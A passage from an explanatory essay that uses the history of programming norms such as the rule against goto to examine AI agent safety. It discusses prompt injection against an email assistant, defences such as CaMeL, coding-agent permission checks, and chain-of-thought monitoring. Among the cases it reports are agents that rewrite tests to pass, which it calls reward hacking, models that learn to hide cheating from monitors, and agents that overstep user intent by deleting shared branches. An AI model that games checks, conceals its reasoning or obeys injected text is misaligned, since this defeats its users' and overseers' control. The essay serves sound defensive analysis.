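Looking only at campaigns that succeeded or partly succeeded cannot show which conditions are enough to make a norm last. Mills provides two less successful examples, one of which was his call to replace arrays with more restricted structures such as stacks and queues. The rule was simple, violations were easy to see, and a programmer who kept using arrays harmed nobody else. But stacks and queues are poor substitutes in many ordinary programs, such as one that looks up prices by product number. Mills conceded that working without arrays takes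 "a good deal more thinking".

The other proposal concerned how people work. Mills urged programmers not to run their own code before handing it over. They should instead reason through it until they were convinced it was correct. Other people would then test the whole system with inputs like those of real users. He called this cleanroom development. By his account, ordinary programmers made about 50 errors per thousand lines and removed 90 per cent of them by debugging, which left about five. He said cleanroom teams could reach the same level in code that nobody had run.

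Some teams got good results with the method, but most programmers still run their code as they write it. Programmers benefited only after training in a demanding way of reasoning, but they felt the loss of quick trials immediately. Colleagues also couldn't tell from the finished program whether its author had secretly run it.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets out how the conditions apply to five of these cases. Many of the entries are matters of judgement.

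| Condition | Goto | Memory-unsafe languages | Null references | Hidden background tasks | Arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes, but late in FORTRAN and COBOL | Yes, for systems code since about 2015 | Yes, in newer languages | Yes, in several languages | Only for some tasks |
| Direct gain | Yes | Yes for Google, less for owners of old code | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Visible breaches | Yes | The language and "unsafe" blocks, but not the errors | Only in newer languages | Not inside libraries | Yes |
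| Simple rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falling cost | Yes, but after the argument | Mostly, except for rewriting | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Defaults | Yes, gradually | For some new code | In newer languages | Rarely | No |
| Exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Harmless holdouts | Mostly | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Result so far | Lasted | Spreading in new code | Lasting in newer languages | Spreading beside the old form | Did not spread |

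A replacement for the old practice looks necessary, since every change that spread had one. Warnings about memory safety came decades before Rust, but the shift in systems code came soon after it. Dijkstra also remembered programs on the early machines that rewrote their own instructions. Programmers largely gave up this technique once the hardware offered other ways to step through a list and return from a procedure.

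Whoever decides whether to change also seems to need a direct benefit from changing, at least where nobody can compel them. This condition distinguishes Google from the volunteer with an old C library better than any other does. The strict rule against early exits is a useful test. It was as simple and visible as the milder rule and came from the same movement, but it gave programmers little benefit, and it faded.

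The other conditions seem merely helpful. The case of arrays shows that a simple rule, visible breaches and harmless holdouts are not enough, even together. Memory safety is spreading even though its holdouts can do great harm, so a change can begin without harmless holdouts. They may matter more for finishing it, since goto's opponents could leave old programs alone, while old C code continues to endanger people. Falling cost came too late to be necessary for goto. Whether a rule must allow exceptions is harder to judge, because the one clearly strict rule also lacked a good replacement.

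Defaults are hard to classify because they are partly a result of the norm's success. Once a language or course adopts a norm, newcomers learn it without having to be persuaded, and that is much of what it means for a norm to last. But a default doesn't have to be a ban. C still has goto, and C programmers mostly use it with restraint.

These conclusions rest on very few cases. Eight conditions that can each hold or fail make 256 combinations, and the table has five columns. The cases also influenced one another. Smith modelled structured concurrency on the story of goto, and Rust's designers drew on decades of earlier languages. All the cases come from programming, where people can usually try a new method with little effort and go back if they dislike it. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows which changes succeeded, and may be tempted to find a direct gain wherever one is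 needed. A single norm that lasted without a replacement would show that a replacement is not always necessary.

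## What in an AI agent resembles an unrestricted jump?

The closest counterpart to an unrestricted jump is an agent's freedom to choose any next action after reading text that a stranger may have written. This freedom is most dangerous when the agent holds private data and can send it elsewhere. Researchers have built agents that choose their actions before they read such text. In tests, these agents resisted nearly every attack but completed fewer tasks.

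Some agent software contains a literal goto. *RunAgent*, a 2026 system that carries out numbered plans written in English, has a demonstration that begins with "goto step 4". Anyone who reads the plan can see where that jump leads. It is much harder to see what may happen in the loop that runs most agents:

```
text = the user's request
repeat
    action = the model's choice, given text
    if action is "finish" then stop
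    result = carry out action
    text = text + result
end repeat
```

This program is well structured by the standards of the 1970s, with one loop and one exit. But the model makes every important decision in a single line, and any action can follow any other.

The programmer Simon Willison described the most dangerous case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He explains that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

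### An email assistant with no fixed plan

Suppose the shopkeeper has an assistant that can search the shop's mailbox and read, send and delete messages. The shopkeeper asks it to send the accountant the total from the bakery's latest invoice. If all goes well, the assistant finds the bakery's email, reads it and sends the accountant one message.

Dijkstra wanted a reader to be able to say, at each point in a program, what may have happened so far. Before the assistant opens an email, the model has seen only the shopkeeper's request and the developer's instructions. It may still make a mistake, but no stranger has influenced it. Once the assistant has opened an email, it may have searched for anything, deleted anything or written to anyone. We can't work out which from its position in the program, because it is always somewhere in the same short loop. Counting passes through the loop gives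 only the number of actions so far, much like the step count that Dijkstra dismissed. A log shows what the assistant did on one run but not what it might do on the next.

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent mistakes part of an untrusted text for an instruction. Anyone who knows the shop's email address can send this assistant such a text. Willison, who coined the term, explains that the user's request and the email reach the model as one sequence of text, and that models cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Prompt injection therefore resembles FORTRAN's assigned GO TO, which took its destination from a variable, more than it resembles the plain goto, except that a stranger can help set the agent's destination.

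According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), an attacker might want to steal information, send messages in the shopkeeper's name or delete an important email. Only theft needs all three ingredients of Willison's trifecta. Removing one of them does not make an agent safe in every respect, because an assistant that could not send anything could still delete messages.

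The simplest protection is to ask the shopkeeper before every action that matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a small burden in a desktop email program but a larger one with a voice assistant. They warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Willison distrusts the filters companies sell to try to recognize attacks, because catching 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through.

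### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. In the strictest, the model only picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. They compare this to a "switch" statement, another name for a case statement. This design would not be enough for the shopkeeper's request, because something has to read the invoice.

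In a more flexible design, the model writes a complete plan before anything opens an email:

```
mail = latest email from the bakery
total = ask a model for the invoice total in mail
send total to the accountant
```

Ordinary software then carries out the plan. Just before the last line runs, the assistant has opened one email, has not deleted or sent anything, and is about to send one message to the accountant. This is true on every run, whatever the email contains, and a reader can work it out from the text of the plan.

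The plan does not guarantee that "total" is the actual total. The email's author cannot add a step, but may be able to change what the accountant receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that when an assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss, a calendar entry could alter the message.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but it never receives untrusted text. The reading model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the planning model can pass along without reading the contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when a tool needs it.

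Developers can also restrict the form of the answer. If the total has to be a number, the email's author can at worst make the assistant send a wrong number. To find every invoice in the mailbox, the assistant could use a separate reading model for each email and accept only yes or no. The author of a malicious email could then make the assistant count it as an invoice, but could not affect how the assistant classified the others.

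This works less well when the answer has to be free text. If the reading model drafts a reply, the draft may mislead its recipient or contain private information, even though the model has no tools.

The division also leaves a gap when an action depends on what an email contains. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the assistant to send the total to the address that the bakery gives for queries. The plan is reasonable, but the address comes from the email, so an attacker may be able to choose it and have the assistant send the total to the wrong recipient.

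### Tracking where data came from

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's command into steps in a Python-like language, then checks that data goes only to the right places. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the software that runs the plan labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy written by the developer checks the call and the labels, then allows or refuses the call.

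A policy for the email assistant might require the recipient's address to come from the shopkeeper. It would allow the message to the accountant and block the one to the address in the bakery's email, even if that address was genuine.

Tracking data without leaving gaps is hard. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in CaMeL's tracking that depends on code that does not run. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a plan sets a variable called "rich" to true, then sets it to false if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the second step doesn't run, so CaMeL doesn't mark "rich" as depending on the balance, although anyone who sees that "rich" is true learns that the balance is high.

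Garby and colleagues designed a small language for agents, LLMbda, to rule out such leaks. They gave a computer-checked proof that a secret cannot affect what outsiders see, apart from whether the program finishes. A programmer can relax the rules about which data to trust, but only with an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find, much as a Rust programmer has to mark unsafe code.

Other agent languages control what a piece of code can access. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent writes programs in a safe subset of Scala, and the compiler checks them before they run. To use a file or a network connection, the code must hold a value that grants access, and the compiler records which of these values each function uses. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same idea to gaps in a program that a model fills in. If the code around the gap has no access to the email tool, nothing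 the model writes there can send an email. In the language Turn (Kizito, 2026), agents never see passwords, only tokens that they can use but cannot print or copy into a message.

### What the restrictions cost

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence.

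Later tests showed a larger drawback. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with two looser designs. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules, and SecureClaw, the paper's own system, also lets the model choose its next action as it goes.

| Design | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Successful attacks (of 629) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 | 195 | 0 |
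| SecureClaw | 59 | 356 | 4 |
| Progent | 59 | 337 | 24 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many harmless tasks as the others. The comparison did not include an undefended agent, and SecureClaw's designers had an interest in the result.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks, with a small model and no attacks, and it completed 49. On 22 others, the plan did not do what the user had asked, which a better model might fix. On the remaining 26, a security policy blocked the plan. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Their own agent did about as well as CaMeL with the policies off, and attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

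These results come from different models and setups, so they do not give a single estimate of how much security reduces an agent's performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the reduction will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models would help with plans that fail, but less with policies that block reasonable requests.

Programmers lost less by giving up goto than users lose when a policy blocks an agent's action. Without Knuth's gotos, the product search ran a little slower but still found the product, whereas the accountant does not get the total when a policy blocks the shopkeeper's message.

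### Can anyone certify an agent?

Structured code made programs easier to prove correct, so a structured agent might also be easier to prove safe. Two results from November 2026 limit how far this reasoning applies.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no method can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent will run the dangerous program, someone has to know whether the first one finishes, and no method can determine that for every program.

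A list of approved tools may not help if it includes an interpreter, which runs any program it receives, because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data. Real agents have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle. But Franco and Gershenson showed that it is still PSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size.

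Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an agent writes and decides whether it may run. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. More generally, no set of rules that a machine can check will approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

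Ordinary programs seldom cause this difficulty. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe program he could identify. The impossibility matters mostly when somebody designs a program to defeat the gatekeeper, which people who attempt prompt injection have a reason to do.

A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by accepting only programs in a form simple enough to check and rejecting all others, including some safe ones. Linux does this for eBPF programs, which extend the running kernel. Its verifier accepts only those it can prove safe.

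Structured code helped people prove particular programs correct, but removing goto did not make every program provable. Programmers can still write any program without goto, including some for which nobody can predict whether they will finish. *Beyond Structured Programming* (2018) therefore treats readability and proof as separate goals.

The languages used to write agents' plans are stricter. CaMeL's version of Python leaves out unrestricted while loops, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a new language with only bounded loops and simple conditionals. If every loop has a limit and every tool returns an answer, every plan eventually ends.

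Nikolaou and colleagues use these restrictions to check plans before they run. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns a plan into a diagram with a limited number of states and marks which values come from untrusted text. A program called a model checker then examines every path through the diagram. In one example, a plan reads messages in a shared channel, has the reading model find Bob's address in them, and writes to that address. This breaks a rule against sending messages to untrusted recipients. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

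CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before cutting a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans as a test. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but most of the rules they chose were ones that CaMeL was not designed to express. CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan because it assumes that any loop may run any number of times. It fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that emerge only during a run, such as who can read a shared file.

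Restricting the plan therefore avoids the impossibility results for rules about which actions an agent may take and in what order. The check cannot show that the reading model returned the right total, or cover what happens after a plan passes a program to an interpreter. An email assistant can work without an interpreter, but a coding agent's main work is to write and run new programs. A sandbox can block a forbidden action when such a program attempts it, even if no one has proved the program safe.

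### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a program with gotos, an agent has no single text to search. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and records of past runs. The model's choices also come from billions of numbers set during training, which no reviewer can read as instructions. A structured design makes the plan visible, but the model writes a new plan for each request, so a colleague cannot review one plan and rely on that review for later requests.

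People can check some limits in advance, such as avoiding the lethal trifecta, because an agent's tools and data sources are usually listed somewhere. But this rule is harder to apply than a rule against goto, because it is not always obvious that a tool can send data out. Willison points out that even a tool that loads an image from the web can carry stolen information to an attacker.

Another difference is that people often want an agent because it can respond to whatever it finds, whereas programmers mostly used goto to build loops and choices, and were content once a language provided these directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed their patterns to stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. In their example of an agent that answers business questions from a database, a fixed plan prevents text in the database from redirecting the agent, but the agent also can't choose a new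 query after seeing the first results. They expect email assistants to lose much less, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions to take.

Some developers want ordinary code to control the sequence of actions even when there is no attacker. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model in charge of a long task drifts and gives too much weight to the latest result. If that is right, the structure that makes an agent more secure might also make it more reliable. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo do not yet show a gain in reliability.

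Nobody has proved an equivalent of Böhm and Jacopini's theorem, which would show that structured agents can do everything useful that unrestricted ones can. A mechanical conversion is easy to write:

```
repeat up to 50 times
    next = ask the reading model which tool to use now
    if next = "search" then search the mailbox
    else if next = "send" then send a message
    else if next = "delete" then delete a message
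    else stop
end repeat
```

This plan has a bounded loop and simple conditionals, but it gives untrusted text the same influence as before. It resembles the goto-free version of the shopkeeper's sales program, in which a variable called "next" replaced the jumps. A system that tracks data could refuse to send or delete anything because the choice depended on untrusted text, but the converted agent would then do less than the original.

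For some requests, the loss is unavoidable. If the shopkeeper tells the assistant to do whatever the bakery asks in its email, the email has to determine what happens next. A developer can limit the assistant to a few harmless actions, but it will then have to refuse anything else the bakery asks for.

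## Are people who build and use agents accepting limits?

People who use coding agents mostly accept limits that don't interrupt them. They nearly always approve an agent's permission requests, and many turn the requests off. In 2026 the makers of leading coding agents began to replace these requests with automatic checks that are on by default. Written appeals for restraint have had less visible effect. The closest parallel to the campaign against goto is a norm among developers against rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning, and two leading companies have broken that norm by accident.

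### How often people say yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative". Users who found the requests tiresome could write rules that let certain commands run without permission. They could also turn off all requests by starting the program with an option called "dangerously skip permissions".

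Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the actions a coding agent proposes are harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they do object to some things. A plan usually comes once and concerns what the user wants done, whereas requests to run commands come by the dozen while the user is trying to do something else.

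Many people turn off permission requests altogether. In mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off either the checks or just the requests about shell commands. About half had written their own rules. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which permits almost anything because the agent can write whatever Python it needs.

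People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes "a steady accumulation of trust". According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the study found that newcomers let everything run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Some of the difference may be because cautious people stop using the tool sooner.

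The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works well for a bad edit, which a programmer can undo, but badly for a deleted database, because stopping the agent after the deletion doesn't restore the data.

Some users decide how closely to supervise an agent based on who its mistakes could harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets the agent work unattended on all his own code but checks its output himself when it reviews a colleague's.

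Demand for broad access goes beyond programmers. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps, spread quickly in early 2026. Much of its appeal was that it could use its owner's files, email and accounts, which is close to the combination Willison had warned about the year before. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, arguably took both attention and concern "to new heights". Attention is weaker evidence of demand than lasting use, and many installations may have been brief experiments. Coding agents offer firmer evidence, as Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

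### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

An approval request protects the user only if the user would refuse a bad one. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command.

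Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic check that Anthropic was preparing to offer in place of the requests blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers added very little to the check, refusing only six of the 116 commands it let through.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone whose files were. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted to ship the check. But the study does show the effect of habit. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more requests. Low stakes cannot explain this fall, because the stakes were equally low at both points.

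Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

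Other developers also came to distrust repeated requests. Gomes and McPeak, who work on Cursor, another widely used coding tool, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully".

### Changing the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers one too.

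In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second model checks riskier actions before they run. Suppose a programmer says "clean up old branches" (old side versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and tries to delete a batch of them. The second model blocks this because the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is hard to reverse. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

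The second model receives what the user wrote and the action the agent proposes. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. Cursor's designers instead let their check open files, because judging a command that runs a script requires knowing what is in the script.

These checks interrupt people far less. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7 per cent of conversations are interrupted at all. Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

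The checks still miss things. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check let 17 per cent of them through. In those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had written "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

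Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test for prompt injection. With the check on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, whereas 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model running with Codex's check. Nearly all of that gap comes from the models rather than the checks, because the average success rate against the newest Claude models was only 0.09 per cent with no check at all. Codex's check did make a large difference, lowering the success rate against the OpenAI model from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

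The change of default meets several of the conditions that helped the norm against goto. Users get a replacement for the requests and benefit immediately. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who adopted the check completed about 25 per cent more code changes, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. Nobody has to persuade each newcomer, either. Garner Health, a healthcare company, turned the check on for all 550 of its employees through a central setting, whereas a campaign for more careful reading would have to hold every user's attention through every session.

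The new default is less clearly a limit. It tightens control for people who had turned all the safeguards off, and it suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. But it loosens control for people who read every request. Anthropic had written that for them the check was "arguably a regression", and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A careful user who had never changed the settings now gets the looser control unless they notice and change the default. The companies that choose these defaults also earn more when agents do more work.

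The rule has also become harder to read. A programmer can read MISRA's rule about backward jumps and tell whether a line of code breaks it. With an automatic check, the answer depends on a model's judgement of what the user intended. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their check allowed on some runs and blocked on others. These inconsistent results usually meant that their policy was unclear.

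### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers wanted developers to agree on a limit that no agent should pass. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They sort systems by how much of a program's course the model decides. The examples here use the shopkeeper's email assistant:

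| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes an email that the program gives it |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Marks an email as an invoice, and the program files it |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Chooses to search the mailbox for "bakery" |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Finds the invoice, reads it and writes to the accountant |
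| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs its own program to sort the mailbox |

At the first four levels, the developer controls which code the model can use and can, for example, block all messages to outsiders. A model that writes and runs new code may do things the developer never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit" in letting models do this. They recommend that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods to verify that it stays within its limits.

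They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. The story supports keeping a person in charge, but those people had independent evidence, while a programmer looking at an agent's fiftieth request of the day usually has only the request.

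Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people want full autonomy, either to study intelligence or because they expect artificial general intelligence to require it. They reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. The position paper *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) took the same position a few months later.

Another reply is that more capable agents need not be more autonomous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who makes the decisions to an observer who only watches. An agent with only a calculator might safely run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools could consult its user before each action. On this view, the developer chooses the level of autonomy and can be held to that choice. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates"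 describing how an agent behaves, which would let others see what the developer chose.

As a norm, the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues has two weaknesses that the rule against goto did not have. The first is that it defines full autonomy inconsistently. Their text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. Ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous under the table's definition, but most developers could say that they comply because the text's definition excludes a coding agent confined to a sandbox.

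The other weakness is the lack of a replacement, since a coding agent that may not write and run code can't do its main job. Developers have also allowed high autonomy in other products. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents, which operate websites for their users, generally ran at the two highest of Feng's levels at the end of 2025. Users of Perplexity's Comet could not easily step in after sending a request until the agent finished.

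### Narrower rules, and what developers disclose

Meta proposed a rule in October 2025 that is much easier to apply. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The shopkeeper's assistant has all three, so someone would have to approve its messages. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers an assistant that deletes emails without sending any.

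The rule is simple, and a developer can usually check whether an agent follows it by looking at a list of the agent's tools. It also allows exceptions. But people often want an agent with all three properties, and the rule's alternative is human approval, which works poorly because people stop reading the requests. An automatic check might work instead, if it is reliable enough.

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agents. The first risk on the list is attackers redirecting an agent's goal, and the list advises developers to give an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. In January 2026 Singapore's government issued a voluntary framework that likewise recommends limiting an agent's tools and choosing in advance which actions need a person's approval. The following month NIST, the American standards institute, started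 work on standards for agents. Security teams can cite these documents, but none of them obliges a developer to do anything, and other people mostly can't see when a developer ignores them.

The index by Staufer and colleagues shows how little outsiders can see. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and relies on public information and letters to the developers. For each agent, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about safety, and they found nothing in 135 of the 240 places. Other gaps include these:

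- Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests.
- Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.
- Nine agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions.
- Four agents that work on their own had no documented way for a user to stop them.

A developer may have safeguards that it doesn't describe, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. They conclude that voluntary reporting is probably not enough.

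Defaults vary as well. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically in the background can run without approval. Companies that sell tools for building agents often let the businesses that buy them choose the safeguards. Those businesses' own customers generally can't find out which permissions the agents have.

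### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers improve these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model produces and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A norm of scoring only the results, and not the reasoning, has spread among the companies that train models, largely by persuasion.

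Suppose a coding agent in training has to make a failing test pass, and it rewrites the test instead of repairing the program. When models cheat this way, their reasoning often shows it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A developer who reads the reasoning can catch the cheating and fix the scoring. But if the training penalizes the phrase, the model may learn to omit it and keep cheating.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's written reasoning is informative. In the usual design of language models, a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The model therefore needs the text on hard tasks, and people can normally follow it because the model learned from human writing. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down but tends to anyway, and that tendency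 is easier to lose.

Dijkstra wanted a program's text to stay close to the process it produces when run. Korbak and colleagues similarly want a model's reasoning to stay close to whatever produces its actions, though they stress that the reasoning is never a complete record.

They ask developers to measure how well people and programs can monitor a model through its reasoning, to publish the results, and to consider them when training and releasing models. They do not call for a flat ban, so a developer might decide that scoring the reasoning is worthwhile if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

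The paper's many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who signed as individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, endorsed it, as did Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had both helped found OpenAI. Few AI safety proposals have had support from so many competing companies. OpenAI went further than the paper and adopted a policy against directly scoring its models' reasoning during this kind of training.

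### Breaches that nobody noticed

Support from researchers did not prevent mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews several cases that Anthropic had disclosed. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid exposing reasoning to the scoring system for the still earlier Opus 4.

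Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. OpenAI then disclosed that it too had accidentally scored reasoning. A new automated search had found this in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

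These cases show that breaches of the norm are much harder to detect than a goto, which anyone can find with a text editor. The models showed no obvious sign of what had happened. Experienced outsiders believed that OpenAI was complying, and OpenAI evidently believed it too. Outsiders know about the breaches only because the companies chose to report them.

The companies could have found the errors with little work. Redwood Research estimates that someone who checked 100 random examples of what the scoring system received would probably have caught the 8 per cent error in a few hours. Another test is to change only the reasoning in a finished episode and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks. It suspects that many teams had each built their own training tasks, with nobody responsible for checking all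 of them.

If that is what happened, a better default would help more than another statement of support. Java's designers left goto out of the language, and a company could similarly build its training software so that the scoring program receives the reasoning only if somebody deliberately passes it on.

The norm does moderately well on the other conditions. Developers have a replacement, since they can score results, and they benefit directly because readable reasoning helps them find faults in their own training. The benefit is uneven, however. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relied little on monitoring the reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

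It isn't always clear what the rule covers. Korbak and colleagues point out that training can shape a model's reasoning even when nobody scores it. If a developer rewards polite and harmless-looking answers, the same habits may carry over into the reasoning, since one model writes both. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that this indirect pressure has done more than the accidents to make the reasoning of Anthropic's models less revealing.

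### A norm that may not be enough

Avoiding stray jumps guaranteed programmers code without them, but developers who never score a model's reasoning may still end up with a model that is hard to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported, reassuringly, that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

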